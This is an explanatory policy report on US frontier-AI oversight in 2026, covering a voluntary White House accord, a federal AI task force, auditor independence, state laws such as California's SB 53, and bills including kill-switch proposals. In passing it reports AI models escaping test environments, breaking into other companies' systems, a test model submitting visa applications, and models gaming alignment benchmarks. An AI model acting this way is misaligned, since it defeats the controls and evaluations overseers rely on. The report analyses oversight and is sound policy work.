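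The signatories disagreed with some of the president's allies about what they had signed. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". David Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which Basu read as declaring the job done. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

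The Accord has no enforcement clause, but it could still have legal effects. Because it is public and its stated purpose is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat a broken commitment as deception. Vague wording would make such a case difficult, since "robust" controls could mean almost anything. The FTC could more easily pursue a company that told customers it had an independent auditor when it did not.

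The Accord might also matter in a negligence suit. Its signatories wrote that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", so a signatory that skipped them would have trouble persuading a jury that a careful company could do without them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department would catch people who misused AI. Duball noted that he left out the FTC, but five days later Trump put the FTC's chairman on a new task force.

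The task force takes its name from the renaming order that Trump signed on the same day as the Accord. CAISI seems to have changed its name too. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, called what appears to be the same body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

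As far as the public record shows, Trump created the SI Force with a social media post on October 4. The Associated Press report published by Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), mentions no executive order or memorandum. Trump wrote that the group would coordinate federal efforts to keep the country in the lead and would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. He did not say what powers the group would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out.

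A president needs no order to ask four of his officials to work together. Without an order or a statute, though, the group has only the powers that its members already hold in their own jobs:

- **Jay Clayton**, the chair, is Director of National Intelligence and coordinates the intelligence agencies.
- **Andrew Ferguson** chairs the FTC, which can demand documents from companies and sue them.
- **Emil Michael** is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. In May he had wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos.
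- **Scott Kupor** directs the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, and used to be a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, so the four are better described as the group's leaders. The Associated Press list includes nobody from the Commerce Department, where the government's main civilian AI testers work.

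The SI Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on Thursday, October 15. This began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027.

The group's first decision was to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers, on three areas of risk:

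- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

The last of these is the closest the administration has come to asking for advice on the incidents of the summer.

The leaders also warned AI companies that they would not put up with "delayed notification", poor fixes or a refusal to accept responsibility. The first case before them was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so their warning did not define "delayed" or set a penalty.

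Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems. This system could add more than anything else the task force has started, because neither the Accord nor Executive Order 14409 asks companies to tell officials about accidents. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord.

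The people chosen may discourage companies from using it. Ferguson's agency is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and Michael's department is still fighting Anthropic in court, so a developer that reports promptly and in full may be supplying evidence for a case against itself.

American aviation deals with this problem by having one agency collect reports and another enforce the rules. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations by those who report. An equivalent for AI would need somebody other than the FTC or the Pentagon to receive the reports, and a promise about how officials may use them.

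### The deadlines of December 3

The Accord had no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the meeting based on the White House's account. Clayton and his three colleagues attended, as did Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The White House published the commitments that evening on one of its X accounts. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

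| Deadline | What each company is to do | Part of the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal checking team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External audit |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
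| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Board committee |

The dates make the pledge easier to check, because in October there was no way to tell whether a company was late. On January 1, a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be newsworthy.

The commitments are still voluntary. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor's report of the meeting, calls the Accord "nonbinding". *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

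Most of the deadlines are also for starting something. A company must hire an auditor by December 31, but the audit has no completion date, so a contract for work beginning in 2028 would satisfy the commitment. The roadmap must include a timeline for the technical controls, but each company sets that timeline itself. The board meeting is only a goal. Of the five items, only the roadmap involves an announcement, and no company has to publish its auditor's findings.

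Companies hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will be checking. The standards are also "internal", so six companies could write six different sets, and the company with the least demanding set would find it easiest to pass.

The task force's 120 days run out 12 days after the January deadlines. Unless Trump extends the period or creates a successor, the people who negotiated the deadlines will have only those 12 days to find out whether the companies met them.

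### How independent would the auditors be?

Financial auditing has dealt with a similar problem for a century. A company's managers know far more about its accounts than investors do and have reasons to make the accounts look good, so an outside accountant examines them and gives an opinion. But the company pays the accountant, who may want to keep the client happy.

The best-known failure was at the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, and it risked losing both if it objected to the accounts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left companies paying for their own audits but changed who chooses the auditor, what else the auditor may sell, and who inspects its work.

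| | Audit of a listed US company | External audit under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A board committee of independent directors | The company; the Accord does not specify who within it |
| Other work for the same client | The law bans many services, such as bookkeeping and designing financial systems | No stated limit |
| Pay that depends on the findings | Banned | No stated ban |
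| What the auditor checks against | Published accounting standards, the same for everyone | Each company's own controls |
| Who sees the opinion | Anyone, in the company's annual report | The board committee; no duty to publish |
| Who inspects the auditor | A federally supervised board that can fine auditors or bar them | Nobody |

The Accord shares one important feature with this system, a committee of independent directors that hears directly from the auditor, so executives can't simply hide an unwelcome report. But under the December timetable, the committee may not meet until a month after the auditor arrives. Unless a board already has a suitable committee, executives will probably choose the auditor who is supposed to check their work. Directors may also be less independent at some companies. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Musk does at SpaceX, so either can replace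 a troublesome director.

The Accord does not define "independent", but evaluators had offered a definition before the signing. The more than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that cited Nadella, want evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with such companies, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions are close to the rules for accountants. The signatories go beyond those rules by also asking each company to use several evaluating organisations with different expertise, and to let them explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

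The letter would give evaluators full control over what they write and let them disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms of the work. The Accord doesn't address any of these points. Access matters because an evaluator who sees only a finished model through a chat window can't judge how the company handled it in training.

The audit's narrow scope may be a bigger weakness than any lack of independence. Under the Accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". If a developer intends to check its test environments for leaks once a month, and does so, an honest, independent auditor could confirm that the control works as intended, even though a model might have been loose on the internet for 29 days. A financial auditor who examines a company's controls judges them against a recognised framework and also gives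 an opinion on the accounts. The equivalent here would be an opinion on whether the models are safe enough to use, which the Accord doesn't require.

The text also lets a company choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator", which can do quite different work. An auditing firm typically reviews records and procedures, and might establish that staff followed the rules on test environments. A research group that evaluates models would try to make the model misbehave. Both kinds of work were needed after the events of the summer, because the models could get into other people's systems and the companies' procedures did not stop them.

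Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the Accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm would gain customers from an accreditation rule, but the question is a good one. After Enron, Congress decided that accountants should not be left to supervise themselves, and AI evaluation is a much younger profession with less agreement about what counts as competent work.

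Some developers have moved ahead of the Accord. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's plan to let independent evaluators assess its models will produce meaningful oversight. A company that sets its own terms of access can also narrow them later.

Accountants and legislators built the financial auditing system over decades, so it would be unfair to expect the Accord to match it in a few months. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange were already hiring outside auditors before federal law required it in the 1930s, which gave legislators experience to build on. Auditors who start work at six AI companies this winter may learn which controls are worth checking, and the line about codifying the steps leaves room for a law that uses what they learn. Very strict rules might also leave too few qualified evaluators, since the pool is small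 and six companies are hiring at once.

But several of the missing protections do not depend on technical progress. A company can already let its board committee choose the auditor, ban payment that depends on the result, and publish the auditor's name and contract terms. Clayton should know these rules well. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), which enforces the independence rules for accountants and revised them under him in 2020. His working group on the Accord could propose similar terms at the companies' next meeting on standards, without waiting for Congress.

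## How do the orders bear on state laws and bills in Congress?

California law already requires some of what the Accord leaves voluntary, and New York law will do so from January 1, 2027. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to curb state AI laws, but the order could not cancel any of them. Congress could cancel them, and the administration has asked it to. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI rules nor a federal rule for frontier models.

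### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and acts of Congress override state laws that conflict with them. An agency's rule can also override state law if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. A president's instruction cannot override state law on its own.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. President George W. Bush had told state courts by memorandum to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court required. Texas refused, citing its own rules of criminal procedure. The Supreme Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor a self-executing treaty had given the president power to set those rules aside. An order against state AI laws has less legal support than Bush's memorandum, which was meant to fulfill a treaty obligation, because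 Congress has never passed a general AI law for those state laws to conflict with.

Because Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, a company can take part in the federal framework and obey every state law at the same time.

### What the December 2025 order did instead

Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register, calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs agencies to pressure the states until Congress enacts one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the order as protection from inconsistent and costly state rules. The order has three main tools.

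**Lawsuits.** The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026. Its first known case concerned Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump had singled out in the order. xAI sued to block the law in April, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side later that month. In May, before any court had ruled on whether the law was constitutional, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one. The administration could fairly count this as a success, although Colorado's legislators had been trying to rewrite the law since 2024. The case settled nothing about laws on frontier models, because it concerned bias in decisions such as hiring and lending.

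The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to list "onerous" state laws, but it missed the deadline. This also delayed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models within 90 days of the list's publication.

The Commerce Department also had to make states with listed AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows. The condition applies only to "non-deployment" funds, which are left over once a state has paid to build its network, and a state can't lose them until the department lists its law. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state could keep such a grant by agreeing not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasted.

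Each tool also has a legal weakness. Congress can attach conditions to federal money, but officials generally can't add conditions that Congress never authorised, a limit that courts applied to Trump's order on "sanctuary" cities. The FCC needs authority over a subject before it can stop states from regulating it. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the commission's blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules because it lacked that authority, and Congress has given it even less authority over AI.

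The task force can argue that state laws burden interstate commerce, but that argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from pigs raised mostly in other states. A free speech argument is more promising. The Commerce Department's list was supposed to include laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content. A developer or the Justice Department could try the same argument against the reports that California now requires on frontier models. California would reply that it asks for facts about a product's dangers, which governments have long required manufacturers to disclose.

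### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model, or begun to train one, with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates. A large developer must:

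- publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and handles the internal use of its models, and then follow it
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
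- report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Smaller frontier developers must also disclose incidents and publish a shorter report, but only large developers can be fined. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be fined.

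The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which makes their promises binding and gives the law more force than the size of its fine would indicate. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nobody could have made that accusation under Executive Order 14409. However, a company can protect itself by writing a vague framework.

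The definition of an incident is narrow. Model theft or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without such harm, a developer has to report mainly if a model deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke this. Several of the break-ins that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 might therefore not have qualified.

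New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, which they did in early 2026. The amended act drops the ban on unsafe releases and closely follows California's text, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million.

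New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Suppose a company discovers an incident on March 1, 2027, and determines the same day that it counts as critical in both states. The company must report it to New York by March 4 and to California by March 16. No executive order sets a deadline for reporting it to the federal government.

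Both laws exempt companies with low revenue from their heavier duties. This spares small companies, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion.

Neither state can stop a developer from training or releasing a model under these laws. Florida's attorney general tried to go further in September 2026 by asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models. Judges usually grant such orders before a trial only if the state is likely to win and the harm would be hard to undo. They also try to fit the order to the harm, so a ban on a particular practice would be easier to obtain than a halt to all new models. The White House would find it hard to prevent such lawsuits, because the December order targets state AI laws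 and a state attorney general can often sue under ordinary consumer-protection law instead.

### The White House asks Congress

Congress had already refused once to restrain state AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a pause on them from Trump's tax bill, even though White House advisers and large technology companies supported the pause, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Republican leaders then tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December, shortly before Trump signed his order.

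The order told two White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. They could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own use of AI. The order made no such exception for state laws on catastrophic risk, so the advisers could propose overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026, as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The framework asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects national security. States could still enforce general laws, such as fraud laws. The framework also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator and recommended relying on existing agencies and industry standards. It recommended that national security agencies have the technical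 capacity to understand what frontier models can do, which would place no duty on developers.

The White House said in a news release quoted by Maui Now that the framework could succeed "only if it is applied uniformly across the United States". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, saw some good steps in it but little substance (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework*, 2026). Six senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December order (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz, 2026). The bill would protect state laws but would not itself impose duties on developers.

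### Bills in the House

House members went further than the White House on frontier models. In June 2026 a bipartisan pair released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, which would have imposed duties on large developers and banned state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would still have let states regulate how people use AI.

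Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a risk framework and a safety report before each new frontier model. They would also有 to report accidents to CAISI, which the bill would establish in law. Auditors licensed by CAISI would check the companies, and each violation could cost $1 million. Some in the industry called the auditing regime aggressive, while Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called overriding state law a "non-starter".

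In July, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, followed with *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk repeats parts of California's SB 53 almost word for word, including the exceptions for publicly available information and lawful federal activity.

On incidents, though, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. Three of its four kinds of critical incident require no harm, so it would be more likely than SB 53 to cover a model that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers and require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry. A supporter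 quoted by Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases, praised the bill's "meaningful emergency response authority".

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, focuses on that emergency power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to take emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

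### Two blocked bills in the Senate

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a weaker shutdown requirement. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but would let the company decide when to use it. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote if no senator objects.

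Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because he feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for "drug prescription analysis", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His complaint is fair because the bill is loosely drafted, and a threshold like California's could address it. Instead of the bill, Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

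A shutdown switch lets a developer turn off a model on its own servers, but not a copy that someone has stolen or downloaded. If the developer alone controls the switch, the model stays on until the developer notices the problem and is willing to lose the revenue.

Warner's bills would give the government more access to frontier models. In July 2026 Warner introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would require developers to register these models and give the NSA access at least 21 days before putting them on the market. Developers would have to hand over the model weights and the software needed to run them, not just an account for sending questions. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists a fine of at least $100,000 for each day a model stays available in violation. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* points out, however, that developers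 would not have to wait for the NSA to finish its tests, and that the bill has no process for settling disagreements about the results.

Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and extend the access period to 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases. Warner sought unanimous consent for the bill on September 29, the day Trump and the six companies signed the Accord, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

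A single senator can block such a request, so neither objection shows how a full vote would have gone. In mid-September, senators from both parties were also negotiating a more ambitious bill, which would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Meanwhile, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a bill of their own (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By September 29 the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who joined the AI executives at the White House that day, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call (2026), *Congress continues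 back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

The November 3 elections left little time to revive any of this, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Kennedy had predicted that an AI bill would probably be impossible even in the weeks after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

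The table compares the two orders with the state laws and two of the bills.

| Instrument | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer or overseer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | State AI laws that conflict with federal policy | None on developers; agencies must challenge or list the laws and restrict funds | Justice and Commerce departments | States may lose some federal money |
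| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | None; developers may give early access | None for developers | None |
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
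| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's, but report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and safety reports; report accidents; undergo audits | CAISI and auditors it licenses | $1 million per violation |
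| Secure A.I. Development Act (Senate bill) | Placing a covered frontier model on the market | Register the model; give the NSA access 21 days before | NIST keeps the register; the NSA tests | At least $100,000 a day |

### One federal rule or many state rules

The administration argues mainly on practical grounds that a model goes on sale in every state at once, so its developer may have to satisfy the strictest state's rules or all the states' rules together. In his order, Trump warns of "50 different regulatory regimes" that would be especially hard on start-ups, and Cruz similarly argues against what he calls a chaotic patchwork, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

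That was a reasonable objection to Colorado's original law, which covered ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions about people. It applies poorly to the frontier laws. New York rewrote its act to match California's, so a company can meet most of both with the same documents, and the revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the heavier duties. The objection is stronger when applied to future laws, since a third state could require something that the first two don't.

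State laws also raise a democratic objection: if California's rules decide how a company tests its models for the whole country, people in Texas live under a law they had no vote on. States are also poorly placed to judge some of the dangers, since California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have the NSA's knowledge of how foreign hackers work. That lack of expertise is a strong reason for federal agencies to do the testing, but a weaker one for stopping a state from asking a company to publish its safety plan. SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect national security, and the state can accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard if one ever exists.

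Supporters of state action argue for it largely because Congress has not acted. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, argued after the 2025 vote that states have every right to protect their residents until Congress passes a national law, and that Congress can then choose among the best of their approaches (Blackburn, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*). By Blackburn's count, 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had spoken out against the pause. The FRONTIER Act borrows from SB 53, which suggests that Congress can draw on state laws in this way. The usual reply is that Congress may never choose, and that companies will meanwhile have built their procedures around the laws of whichever states legislated first.

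Much of the disagreement is about what would replace the state laws. The pause that the Senate rejected in 2025 offered no federal duties in exchange. Amodei, whose company would have benefited from fewer rules, called a ten-year version "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models. The June House draft would have replaced the state laws with comparable federal duties and outside audits, which would be much better for anyone worried about frontier models. If Congress overrode the states without such duties, the public would lose the only safety reporting requirements and incident deadlines written specifically for frontier developers that any US government can now enforce.

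## Is voluntary review enough?

No federal law requires a developer to let officials examine a model before release. People who agree that the most capable models are dangerous disagree about whether Congress should require this. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether companies keep their promises, and better records could settle some of those questions.

### Four positions

The main argument for voluntary cooperation is speed. David Sacks used it against the May draft and also claimed that reviews would help China. Recent events partly support the argument about speed. CAISI signed testing agreements with three more companies within a month of the Mythos announcement, whereas the Commerce Department never finished the reporting rule under Biden's order. Vice President Vance argued against regulation more generally in Paris in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos, when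 he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

The claim about China is harder to assess. A review before release delays sales and customer feedback, but the developer can keep using the model internally and training the next one. A one-month delay for each of twelve models would therefore not put the developer a year behind.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants binding rules. He welcomed Trump's admission that AI is a threat but said the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that educates the public about advanced AI, asked Congress to make the review mandatory. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, expected big technology companies to cut corners on safety if it stayed voluntary.

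Competition is a better argument for this position than developers' bad character. A developer that holds a model back for another month of tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even if every executive would prefer to wait, each has a reason to release first. A rule that binds all developers removes this disadvantage of waiting.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that circulated in November, proposes a fuller system of binding oversight. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards with required safeguards for each level, similar to the safety levels biology laboratories use for pathogens. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as in federal bank supervision, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

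Sacks also holds a third position, that voluntary review will become licensing. Once agencies have testers, a threshold and a routine, Congress would have to change little to make the process compulsory. Officials also have an incentive to be cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent but probably not for a useful model that arrived late. The clause against licensing in Executive Order 14409 gives limited protection, because a later president can drop it. Some supporters of regulation share part of this worry. The Center for American Progress described the government's actions in the summer of 2026 as a de facto licensing system.

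The Federation of American Scientists accepts voluntary review but objects to taking the results on trust. Its October paper, by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes outside assessors and names four candidates: a security centre at the nonprofit MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four are independent of developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The paper also asks for published criteria for trusted partners.

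The proposal would be an improvement, but the assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. All four centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The proposal also leaves participation voluntary, so it would improve the evidence only about models that developers submit.

In September, the Federation of American Scientists had complained more broadly in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also test models, so "entirely" is too strong, but neither can make a company submit one.

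Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early even to talk of auditing. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants companies to disclose their evidence so that others can work out what the standards should be. This makes it hard to write binding rules soon, because a law that required today's tests might lock in bad ones. Congress could avoid that by first requiring companies to disclose their evidence.

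### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Both companies accept government testing. OpenAI said within days of the signing that it would comply with the June order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). But it did not want the limits on GPT-5.6 to become a long-term default. In 2025 it had proposed relief from state AI laws for developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government.

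Anthropic has given more support to binding rules. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, although it would have preferred a federal standard, and Amodei has asked Congress for disclosure rules. But *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said the June order to cut off foreign users was disproportionate.

By the autumn, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits, and Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. Amodei wrote an essay on pacing frontier AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting it, warned that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Mills (2026) reports both statements in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too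 unsafe*.

These statements support the argument about competition, since a company that could easily slow down alone would have less need for industry-wide limits. Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing their reinforcement learning on their own to improve safety. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. But the companies are also under pressure to grow. In September Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu.

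A company gives up little by calling for limits in general terms, and a company that is ahead may gain if everyone has to slow down at once. The companies' support would be more convincing if they endorsed a specific bill with thresholds and penalties that applied to their own next models.

### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The most detailed evidence concerns the promises companies made to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 signatories: seven from July 2023, eight from that September, and Apple from July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats.

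Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 53%. The table gives the results for the largest developers, as well as Nvidia, which later signed the Accord, and Apple, which came last.

| Company | Indicators met, of 30 | Score | Indicators met on securing model weights, of 3 |
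|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% | 2 |
| Google | 23 | 77% | 1 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% | 2 |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% | 1 |
| Meta | 20 | 67% | 0 |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50% | 0 |
| Apple | 4 | 13% | 0 |

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the other results, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, which makes at most 10 of a possible 48, or 20.8%.

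The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated images and audio, is also inflated. Half of the companies made no models that generate such content, and most of those got full marks because the promise did not apply to them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

The most relevant result for Executive Order 14409 is that only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through their 2024 agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Google and Microsoft had also promised in July 2023 to share information, but did not sign testing agreements until May 2026, after Mythos had alarmed the White House.

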